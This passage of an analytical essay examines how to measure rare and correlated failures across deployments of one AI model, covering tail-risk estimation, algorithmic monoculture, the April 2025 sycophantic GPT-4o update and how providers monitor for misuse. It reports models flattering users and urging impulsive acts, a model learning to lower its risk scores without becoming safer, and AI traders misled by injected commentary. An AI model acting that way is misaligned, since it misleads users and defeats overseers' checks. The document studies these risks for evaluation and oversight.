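Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrain the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. On the toxic questions, a gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of about 3. They warn that a model may learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer, so developers should also check the model with measurements that were not used in training.

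Another weakness of Jones and colleagues' study is that it mostly measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, although a model can word the same instructions in many ways. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the chance of any harmful answer. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model, collect its answers, and correct for how much less likely the original model was to give them. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer answers than repeatedly asking the original model, but requires access to the model's weights.

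They also show how much harmful behavior a test can miss if it asks each question only once. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of a set of harmful questions when asked each one once. When asked each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For one question to Microsoft's Phi-4, a harmless-looking change of wording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

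Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of 7,725 questions to predict the worst case among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. This supports the basic approach, but there were only a little over twice as many questions in the rest as in the 30%, and all of them came from the same pool of reworded questions. The result doesn't show that the method can predict what will happen with a million times as many questions from new customers.

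Any such probability depends on the mix of inputs as well as the model. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often twelve models produced excessively long answers, and tested ten of them for endless repetition. Their estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they say the figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in real use. A figure from one deployer's traffic may therefore be wrong for another's, even though the weights are identical.

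### Data that would settle the size of the gap

For a real model, we would first need to know how much of its use the separate limits cover. The provider's records could show what share of requests comes from companies with a written operating envelope, from the provider's own products, and from customers who have set no limits. For downloaded copies, someone would have to survey the users.

Next, an evaluator would need a random sample of real tasks from every major kind of use, including the business traffic that OpenAI left out. The 1,000 deployers together would handle 3 million tasks in about seven hours. If the failure rate were 1 in a million, a sample of that size would contain about 3 failures. An automated grader that wrongly flagged 1 task in 10,000 would raise about 300 false alarms, which people could check by hand. Failures that the grader missed would be a bigger problem, because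 nobody would check the tasks it didn't flag. The evaluator could hide known failures in the sample to find out how many the grader catches.

For rarer failures, even samples of this size would be too small. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its tests on inputs where failures are likely, then corrects the estimated error rate for that choice. This method gives precise estimates for error rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, but an evaluator would have to show that it also works at 1 in a million or below. The method would also miss a danger if nobody knew which inputs to concentrate on.

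Each failure's record should include the time, the model version and the kind of task, so that the evaluator can see whether failures cluster. The evaluator would also have to follow up a sample of cases to find out what happened to customers and third parties. These follow-ups would still miss the general loss of trust in photographs, because it can't be traced to any single failure.

The evaluator could then compare the measured harm with the sum of the deployers' own limits for the same uses. If the harm were far below the sum, the limits would be valid but loose, and pooled evidence could tighten them. If it were consistently above the sum, some deployers would have set their limits too low or left out harm to outsiders or harm from combined outputs.

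## Whether deployments of one model fail together

How bad the worst year can get depends on how strongly failures are correlated across deployments. *Correlated failures* occur together more often than they would by chance. Researchers have repeatedly measured this correlation, but mostly between different companies' models answering the same test questions. They know much less about correlation between deployments that run on the same weights but do different jobs, such as a shop's refund agent and a hospital's admissions assistant.

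### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term is an analogy to farming, where one disease can destroy the harvests of all the farmers who plant the same variety of wheat. People usually described algorithmic monoculture as a trade-off, in which the shared algorithm does better than the alternatives in normal times but fails everyone at once when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even in normal times.

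In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm either has its own staff rank the candidates or buys a ranking from a vendor that offers both firms the same one. The firms choose in random order, and the second takes the best candidate left on its list.

Suppose two firms take turns hiring one candidate each from a pool of two good candidates and one bad one. Every ranking puts a good candidate first, with either equally likely, but 20% of staff rankings put the bad candidate second. If the firms rank separately, the second firm hires the bad candidate only when its ranking contains this error and its first choice is already gone, which happens 10% of the time. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate, making the error 15% of the time. But if both firms use its ranking, the second firm always finds its first choice gone, so it hires the bad candidate 15% of the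 time.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a stronger result. Under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both would hire better people on average if both relied on their own staff. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that a related kind of hiring market can lose from monoculture, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The paper leaves open whether this is true of other models of monoculture.

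In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) examined who bears the errors. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If their errors are unrelated, almost nobody is wrongly rejected by all ten. If the employers share one algorithm and look for the same things, all ten may wrongly reject the same 10% of applicants. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so an audit of any one employer would miss the difference.

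### Three comparisons

Evidence about shared failure comes from three kinds of comparison, and writers often use evidence from one to support a claim about another. The first is between copies of one model that do the same task under the same instructions, as when a thousand shops install the same refund agent. The second is between models from different providers. The third is between deployments of one model that have different instructions, tools, data and checks, and it bears most directly on operating envelopes.

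Researchers have measured the correlation between copies and between providers, but most claims about one model in differently limited deployments are still assumptions. For example, the Australian research group Gradient Institute warns of "monoculture collapse" in Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. The paper gives a plausible but hypothetical case in which five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one model, miss the same new scheme and so report high confidence that the payments are legitimate.

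### How often different providers' models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. It used data from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. Two good models will agree on right answers, so the paper considered only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the first leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

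Models from the same company shared more of their mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The best models from two providers may therefore have more mistakes in common than two mediocre ones would.

These percentages don't show how often two models fail at once. Random guessing is also too low a baseline for agreement, because a question with one tempting wrong answer will lead many test-takers to the same mistake even when they answer independently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allow for this by estimating how strongly each question's wrong answers attract other models and counting only the agreement beyond that level.

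Researchers looked for a way to predict which models would fail together. They collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how many patterns each pair of models shared in their texts, using a compression program similar to those that make zip files. They then tested the models on ten unrelated sets of questions with definite answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, correlated failure averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar texts and 0.086 among those with the least similar. Similarity in the meaning of the answers, by itself, predicted almost none of the correlated failure.

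After allowing for accuracy and meaning, the rank correlation between textual difference and shared failure was weak (−0.216) but negative on all ten tests. Even the least similar pairs failed together more often than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou tested the models without tools or surrounding software and left complete agents to later work.

Correlated mistakes also reduce the benefit of asking several models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 is perfect correlation. At that level, averaging the three forecasts reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones (Spiro estimates 1.3). Leaving out 154 questions whose answers may have been in the models' training data hardly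 changed the correlation.

Part of that 0.77 correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who gave it a low probability is wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from other research, so the gap may be partly due to differences in the questions asked.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) combined GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama to decide how bets on public events had turned out. The models' errors had correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. Combining the models raised accuracy by 1 percentage point, compared with the roughly 9 points expected if their errors had been independent.

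A simulation by Kim and colleagues gives more support for using different models. Each of 20 employers used a model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. When all 20 used one model, 75% of applicants got no interview anywhere, because every employer picked the same quarter. When the employers used different models, about 20% got no interview. With random rankings, the figure would be 0.3%. The different models' rankings were therefore far from independent, but using them still got many more applicants an interview. Some of the 20% who got none may have been poor candidates.

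### Whether the shared errors reach people

Deployments can also fail together if people in different organisations take the same bad advice from AI. Spiro looked for this on Metaculus, a forecasting website, using 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Users' forecasts moved towards those the models later gave, but they also moved towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for this, the models' additional influence was too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.36).

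This is weak evidence that people resist the models' biases. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Spiro calculates that a proper test would need about 500 questions. Metaculus users are also unusually good forecasters, and were much more accurate than the best of the three models. A loan officer who checks 300 AI recommendations a day may be easier to influence.

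Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT, human forecasters overestimated probabilities in roughly the same subject areas as the models did. This could mean that the models learned the bias from human writing. But the comparison covered only five subject areas, so it is only weak evidence.

### The aggregation floor

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied AI traders, using both different models and copies of one model. To compare different models, they gave seven of them the same 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and studied what was left. This remainder isn't always a mistake, but it matters if many traders share it, because it then moves the price for reasons unrelated to value.

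If the remainder has variance σ² for each of N traders and an average correlation ρ between traders, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

As traders join, the (1 − ρ)σ²/N part shrinks and the ρσ² part, which Ross and colleagues call the *aggregation floor*, stays the same. The variance for a single model was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so the correlation was a little under 0.5. The average of 100 models would have had a variance of about 0.0002 if they were independent, but with this floor it would be about 0.0101. Nagaraj and Lee had predicted such a floor for agents that share a model, and Ross and colleagues found one among agents that don't.

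Pairs of more capable models had more correlated remainders, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more providers would not address the main cause of correlation. Their evidence is too weak to support this, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and at most four pairs can have shared a provider. Kim and colleagues studied hundreds of models and found that sharing a company did make a difference.

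### A market full of copies

Ross and colleagues simulated a market in a single asset, whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Copies of one model traded alongside "noise traders", simple programs that bought and sold at random. The larger the share of AI traders, the closer the price stayed to the true value. The copies' similarity did not make the average price less accurate while their reasoning was right.

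Ross and colleagues then gave every AI trader the same market commentary in every round, claiming that the displayed estimate of value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI, the average gap between price and true value grew to between five and seven times the gap with noise traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, down from 100% with neutral commentary.

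This shows how much damage copies can do together, but the common cause was the commentary that every trader received, not a flaw specific to one set of weights. The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the agents were partly doing as they were told. Ross and colleagues expect shared information of this kind to mislead a mixture of models too. Every agent in a given market also had the same instructions, tools and limits, so the study can't show whether varying these would have helped.

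### One model with different instructions

The experiments closest to a comparison of envelopes give one model different roles. *Social Chain of Thought* (2026) compared agents' errors case by case. When two agents ran on Qwen-2.5-32B, their errors had a correlation of 0.690 if they had the same persona (the role set by their instructions) and 0.648 if they had different ones. On Gemma-4, the correlation fell from 0.667 to 0.644. These reductions are small, and the margins of error overlap.

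*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) had the same model check claims as an advocate, a domain expert and a sceptic, and found a larger effect for the sceptic. The advocate's and the expert's errors had a correlation of 0.858, so changing the job title made little difference. The sceptic's and the advocate's errors had a correlation of 0.516 overall and 0.288 on one set of claims, but they were still closely correlated on other sets. Telling a model to look for faults may therefore reduce the correlation between errors more than telling it to act as a different kind of professional, which is the more common instruction in an envelope.

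How strongly a model's errors are correlated varies with the task and the setup. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), agents from the same model family often succeeded and failed together more than agents from different families. The correlation was much stronger on trivia than on school mathematics, and it often rose when agents read one another's answers.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) also varied the software around the model. It repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people separately wrote the same missile-defence program and often made errors on the same inputs. This time, AI coding agents wrote the program, using 23 models, five kinds of agent software and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a first screening, and the researchers ran these programs on a million inputs.

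At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if failures were independent. Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. Among pairs of programs that each had some failures, 65% of pairs from the same agent software failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different agent software. Each kind of software mostly ran its own company's models, so the software's effect on this small difference can't be separated from that of the weights.

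All these experiments give every agent the same problem. A refund agent and an admissions assistant rarely receive the same input, so they have fewer chances to make the same mistake at the same time. On the other hand, the experiments keep each model fixed, so they don't show what happens when the provider changes it for everyone.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made such a change on 24 and 25 April 2025, when it released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

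OpenAI trains such updates partly by having the model write answers, scoring them with several *reward signals*, and adjusting the weights towards answers that score well. For this update, it added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

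Before release, the new version did well on standard questions about mathematics, coding and general chat. It also passed OpenAI's safety tests, which concentrated on harm by malicious users and on subjects such as suicide and health. A small number of users tried it, and a comparison of their reactions with those of other users suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable results over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

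User approval was a particularly poor guide to whether the model should be released. People tend to like answers that flatter them, so asking more users for their opinion could have made the evidence for release look stronger. To find the problem, an evaluator had to decide in advance that excessive agreement was a fault and then count how often it occurred.

OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model before each conversation. OpenAI says this change quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new problems. The episode lasted about five days.

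OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. That figure indicates how many people a single change can reach, but not how many it harmed, and OpenAI did not publish an estimate of the harm. Even with identical weights and nearly identical instructions, the damage depended on what people used the model for. Someone who asked for a spreadsheet formula may have got the same answer as the week before, while someone thinking of stopping their medication may have got dangerous encouragement.

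### Customers on fixed versions

Businesses that use a model through OpenAI's programming interface can choose a *snapshot*, a fixed version that OpenAI offers so that "performance and behavior remain consistent". They can also use a name that always points to the newest version. In early 2025, the name "gpt-4o" pointed to a snapshot from August 2024, according to a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*. Another name, "chatgpt-4o-latest", pointed to whatever version ChatGPT was using.

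A shop whose refund agent ran on the August snapshot should therefore have missed the sycophantic update. A business that used "chatgpt-4o-latest" probably received it, since OpenAI had applied the previous month's update to that name as well as to ChatGPT, according to its *Model Release Notes*. This is an inference from how the names worked, because OpenAI discussed only ChatGPT in its two statements on the incident. The shop would have had little reason to choose the changing version anyway, because that version could not call functions, which a model does to operate a refund tool, and OpenAI recommended other models for most business software.

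OpenAI still offers a model name that points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses. It updated that version on 7 October 2026 and again advised customers to use other models in finished products. The number of customers who ignore this advice is not public. An insurer or regulator would need it to estimate how much business use the next faulty update could affect.

Fixed versions protect well against a bad update because groups of customers switch versions at different times, but they don't protect against a fault already in the version a customer uses. Customers who stay on an old version also miss any correction that the provider makes only in a newer one.

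### What might keep failures apart

OpenAI's emergency change to the system prompt is evidence in favour of envelopes, because it apparently reduced the sycophancy without changing the weights. A customer who had already instructed the model to answer bluntly might have seen less sycophancy from the start. However, OpenAI published no measurements of the effect, and the personas in *Social Chain of Thought* made little difference. Instructions probably work best against a fault that somebody has already identified.

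Checks outside the model are more likely to be independent of it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) considers what happens when one family of models writes, defends and tests software. Ghanem argues that a model checking code will tend to miss the same flaws as a related model that wrote it, while ordinary analysis programs and formal proofs don't share those blind spots for the types of fault they cover. Ghanem presents the claim that all three roles fail together as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

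An outside check, such as the refund agent's daily limit, can reduce the losses when deployments fail together. Suppose an update makes the agents of 1,000 shops grant almost every refund customers demand. Without a daily limit, the shops could lose $40,000 each in a day, or $40 million in total. With the $2,000 limit, they would lose at most $2 million in total, which is 95% less. But all 1,000 shops would still reach their limits on the same day, so the failures would be as correlated as before.

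An envelope can thus keep the harm from failures tolerable even if they remain correlated. This works for harms that a simple program can recognise, such as money leaving an account. It doesn't work for the agent that misstates a customer's rights, because nothing outside the model checks what it writes. And if all 1,000 shops buy their payment check from one supplier, a fault in that check becomes another common cause of failure.

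Having several models vote on an answer gives partial protection. Ron and colleagues formed every group of three from their 48 programs and took the majority result. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst program had failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419. Voting removed mistakes made by only one program in a group, but not the geometrical mistake when two members shared it.

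Sharing a model also has advantages. OpenAI could withdraw its faulty update from every ChatGPT user in about a day. If the same people had been using 50 separately trained models, fewer of them would have encountered that fault, but 50 companies would have had to look for sycophancy and correct it. In June 2025, OpenAI also withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, within a week because automated monitoring found an increase in flagged content. A small provider would have seen fewer cases and might have taken longer to notice.

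The hiring simulations by Kim and colleagues also found that a shared model had benefits. They matched 60 applicants with 30 employers that could each hire one person. When all the employers used the same model, applicants who received offers tended to receive several, so they could choose a job they preferred. Applicants with time to send 30 applications also had less of an advantage over those who sent only one. They were about twice as likely to find work, compared with seven times as likely when employers ranked people at random. Employers did worse with a shared model because the best applicants were less likely to be hired. Employers did best with the newest model from each company, even though those models were more correlated than a random selection, which suggests that accuracy can matter more than variety.

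Leading models from different providers can make the same mistakes, which also weakens the case for requiring customers to use more than one provider. A second provider still protects customers during an outage and against a faulty update. Two companies are unlikely to release the same faulty update on the same day, and OpenAI's update did not change Anthropic's or Google's models.

### An experiment on envelopes

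To measure how much the limits on deployments reduce the correlation between their failures, researchers could copy 100 real deployments of one model into a test environment. They would also build a second version of each, with the same model and task but only generic instructions and no outside checks. All 200 systems would face the same 1,000 problems, adapted to each job, such as a missing policy, a document containing hidden instructions, or a customer who insists on something false. The researchers would record whether the model proposed a harmful action and, separately, whether the action got through.

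They could then use a version of Ghanem's proposed ratio, which divides the number of joint failures by the number expected if the deployments failed independently. The following results for an average pair of deployments are invented.

| | Failures of each deployment | Joint failures if independent | Joint failures observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without envelopes | 50 | 2.5 | 30 | 12 |
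| With envelopes, still correlated | 20 | 0.4 | 4 | 10 |
| With envelopes, independent | 20 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

Joint failures fall steeply in both cases with envelopes. But if the ratio stays at 10, the envelopes have mostly made each deployment safer and have done little to make failures independent of one another. A regulator could then expect fewer failures but should still prepare for many deployments to fail at once. If the ratio falls to 1, the regulator could treat the deployments as nearly independent, at least for the kinds of problem tested.

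The researchers should repeat the test with a second provider's model in half of the deployments, to compare the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the envelope. The ordinary test would show whether deployments share existing weaknesses. To learn how many envelopes can contain a new weakness, the researchers should also switch some deployments to a version of the model deliberately trained to be sycophantic. The deployments would have to differ as much as real ones do, because testing 100 variations on a refund agent would reveal little about deployments in hospitals.

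A provider could run a simpler test with real customers by moving them to each new model version in random order over two weeks and comparing failures between those who had moved and those still waiting. If failures rose much less among customers with strict envelopes, that would be good evidence that envelopes help, although these customers may also be more careful in other ways. The provider would have to count harmful outcomes directly rather than rely on users' opinions, because the people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o before its release mostly liked it.

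## Who can see the total and who can reduce it

Tests like these need records of what the model did and what happened to people afterwards, and different companies usually hold the two kinds of record. The online shop knows that its agent refused a refund, that the customer complained, and that the customer was right. The provider may have the text of that conversation among millions of others, but it rarely hears about the complaint. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes information about how people use a model, how they use the products built on it, and what incidents and other effects follow. A provider can most easily collect the first kind, while deployers know more about their products and customers.

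Regulators and insurers depend mostly on what others tell them, such as the incident reports some laws require and the claims policyholders file. They don't learn about harm that nobody notices. Even the victim may not know that a model was involved, for example when a bank rejects a loan application.

### Studying conversations without reading them

A large provider can't hire enough people to read all its traffic, and many users would object if it did. Anthropic built a different way to study its traffic, a system called Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024).

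Clio takes a sample of conversations and has a Claude model answer a set question about each one, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details. It converts each answer into numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and uses these to group the conversations. It discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The model then writes a title and summary for each group, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information. The groups are arranged from broad headings, such as writing assistance, down to narrow ones. Anthropic's analysts see the groups but not the conversations.

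Clio reconstructed the known topic categories of 19,476 artificial conversations with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that rate, a provider could analyse ten million for about $5,000, which is too little to justify skipping the analysis.

The minimum group size protects privacy, but it also hides rare problems. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how to extract private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a group that is too small. With a minimum of 50 and a sample of 250,000 conversations, a topic must make up at least 1 in 5,000 conversations to appear. A model that invents a company policy once in 100,000 conversations would do so two or three times in the sample, which is too few for Clio to report.

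A provider that already suspects this fault can do better by using a separate classifier to pick out likely cases from all its traffic, then grouping only those. If the classifier worked perfectly on 100 million conversations, it would find 1,000 invented policies. But a conversation may not contain the shop's real policy, and then neither the classifier nor a human reader could tell that the model had invented one.

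Clio's summaries also show what people use a model for more reliably than how often it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however small, and advises them to allow the answer "nothing notable".

### What outside researchers have seen

The appendix describes a pilot in which Anthropic let three outside research teams, at Stanford, Oxford and METR, choose questions for the system. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. Each team received results from about 250,000 conversations but never saw the conversations themselves. Anthropic edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations it reviewed. It says it shared most results about misuse and withheld only descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards.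 The researchers could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic.

Anthropic also asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to spend two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They could not identify anyone, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group. This will make the results safer to share but rare problems even harder to find.

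The pilot used only conversations from individuals' accounts. Anthropic excluded users on business plans and API users, as Tamkin and colleagues had done in 2024. OpenAI's forecasts of unwanted behaviour also left out most business use. The public therefore knows a fair amount about what people ask chat products, but much less about agents that handle refunds or hospital admissions.

### Misuse that shows only across accounts

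People can spread harmful work over several uses that each look acceptable. A provider that compares accounts may recognise a pattern that no single deployer could. For example, Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines, and banned them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes more serious cases. Anthropic's investigators compared the methods and aims of several groups of criminals that appeared to have separate tools and ways of working. They concluded that the groups belonged to one operation, probably made up of affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment not to release it.

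These criminals also stole *API keys*, the codes that identify a customer's software to an AI provider. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Such theft is a serious problem for any argument that relies on operating envelopes, because the limits in the online shop's payment system apply only to the shop's own agent. A thief with the shop's key can send requests to the model without going through that system.

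Even a provider may see only part of an operation. The same report describes Russian-speaking spies who took over the guest wifi of hotels to reach Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. Anthropic saw how they used Claude, while Microsoft had reported on their method of theft in July.

Threat reports don't show how common misuse is. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. In an earlier study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it included only those it had enough detail about. Nobody can infer from them how many attackers went undetected.

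The September report also found no misuse of the Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of illicit *distillation*, which means training another model on their outputs. The models' safeguards may have worked, but attackers may also have preferred cheaper models, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

### Customers whose data the provider doesn't keep

To compare requests over days or weeks, someone has to store them. Many businesses use models under *zero data retention*, an agreement that the provider won't keep their requests or the model's answers. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Approved customers can opt out, but they are then responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules.

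Automated checks still run on these customers' requests. Until recently, though, each check covered only one interaction, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Such a check can stop an obviously dangerous request but can't detect a pattern across several.

Anthropic responded to this problem in June 2026 by requiring 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It predicted in its risk report that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). OpenAI didn't follow, and in August it announced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns in records that stay under the customer's control.

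Anthropic then developed a similar system after talking to more than 100 customers, including large banks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that businesses can keep the records in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys, while Anthropic's software scans them for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials.

OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the account, while Anthropic's system sends alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic's approach works well when a thief has stolen the customer's key, because the customer wants to stop the thief, but less well when the customer is misusing the model. Neither company explains in its announcement whether its software can link different customers' records, which may be necessary to recognise an operation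 that uses several customers' accounts.

Both companies can also restrict these arrangements. OpenAI reserves the right to end zero retention for particular customers when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, but it promises advance written notice, which would alert a dishonest customer. Anthropic can withdraw its arrangement in response to misuse. Its 30-day rule has a large exception, however. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible businesses can use even Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, without retention until the new system is ready for them.

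These systems look for attackers, so they would not flag an agent that wrongly refuses refunds or tells people about deadlines that don't exist. This leaves deployers to deal with much of the everyday harm.

### Resold access and downloaded weights

Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Revenue is only a rough measure of usage, because it leaves out free users and a few expensive tasks can bring in more than many cheap ones. But it shows that resale is a major route to the model.

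A provider can still see customers' activity when another company resells its model. Anthropic applies its retention rules for its most capable models on every cloud platform that offers them. On Amazon's Bedrock, customers have to turn on a setting that shares data with the provider, according to the blog post *AI so smart it's being 'monitored'?* (2026). Google Cloud uses its own abuse monitoring to enforce Anthropic's terms. However, customers' existing settings still apply to older Claude models, and a customer who buys from two clouds may look like two unrelated customers.

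Published figures may not cover use through resellers either. Anthropic made 12,614 reports of child sexual abuse material between January and June 2026 after matching uploads against known images. It says it runs this detection on its own services, so the figure is a poor guide to what happens on the cloud platforms that resell its models.

The provider has no usage data for downloaded weights. The number of downloads would be a poor substitute, because one copy might serve millions of requests and another might never run.

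There seem to be no public figures for how much use runs on downloaded weights or how much runs under zero retention, so outsiders can't tell whether a provider sees 90% of its model's use or 40%. Providers could at least publish what share of the requests they process comes from their own products, from logged business traffic, from traffic without logs, and from cloud platforms. This would give competitors some information about the business, but it wouldn't reveal anything about individual customers.

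A provider can also lose track of traffic it fully controls. When Anthropic's biological weapons filters failed to cover its contractors' chats, about 50,000 people had access to the unfiltered channel, according to The Next Web.

### What providers and deployers can change

Seeing a problem is useful only if someone can do something about it. The main measures reach different harms.

| Measure | What it can reduce | What it leaves or adds |
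|---|---|---|
| **Provider** | | |
| Retrain the model | Faults in the weights, for everyone who moves to the new version | Customers on old versions and downloaded copies keep the fault, and the new version may have others |
| Withdraw a version | Harm specific to that version wherever the provider or a cloud company runs it | Products that worked well on it may break, and their tests no longer apply |
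| Suspend an account | Misuse through that account | The same person can open another account or use another company's model |
| Stage access | Misuse of abilities that most customers don't need | Ordinary mistakes continue, and some honest users lose a useful tool |
| **Deployer** | | |
| Narrow the agent's tools | Damage the agent can do by acting | The agent can still write something false or harmful |
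| Require approval | Mistakes that a reviewer can recognise in time | Tired reviewers may approve almost anything |
| Shut the agent down | All further harm from that deployment | Its customers lose the service, and other deployments continue |

Staged access is unusual because it can prevent harm without anyone first detecting misuse. Anthropic still limits all three Mythos versions to approved partners, while anyone can use the corresponding Fable versions. But a shop's refund agent doesn't need the abilities that Anthropic restricts, so staged access doesn't protect the shop's customers.

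A provider can fix a fault for far more people than a deployer can, but a deployer can often act sooner. A shop that deploys an agent can shut it down within minutes without knowing why it is failing. The provider has to find out whether the fault is in the model, and consider the thousands of customers who have noticed nothing wrong. Suppose a faulty update makes 10,000 shops lose $2,000 a day each, and the provider needs five days to reverse it. Together the shops lose $100 million. If half of them shut down their agents after the first day, the loss falls to $60 million. The provider still has to reverse the update, because the other 5,000 shops may not notice the fault until someone tells them.

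When a key is stolen, the customer should cancel it and the provider should look for the thief in other accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes such a process, in which the company's investigators identify who is behind the activity where they can, ban the accounts involved, and use what they learn to strengthen its safeguards.

Outsiders have little evidence of how well providers' safeguards work. Stelling and colleagues found that no company scored above 50% for its written commitments on safeguards against misuse, and that none proved that its safeguards met its own thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reviewed developers' published safety frameworks and found that only about half described a dedicated system for investigating and responding to incidents. Companies may do more in private than they publish, but a deployer can't rely on safeguards it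 knows nothing about. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that businesses don't control the scope or sensitivity of Anthropic's guardrails and still need their own.

None of these measures would stop a fraudster who already runs a downloaded model, or restore general trust in photographs.

### The price of privacy and secrecy

Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to keep their data from a provider. They may have to tell all their customers when another company starts storing the data, and strict rules may govern who can read it. A provider that insists on keeping records can also drive these businesses away. Customers who are eligible for zero retention can stay on older Claude models or move to a competitor, and either way Anthropic's rule would give it no extra information.

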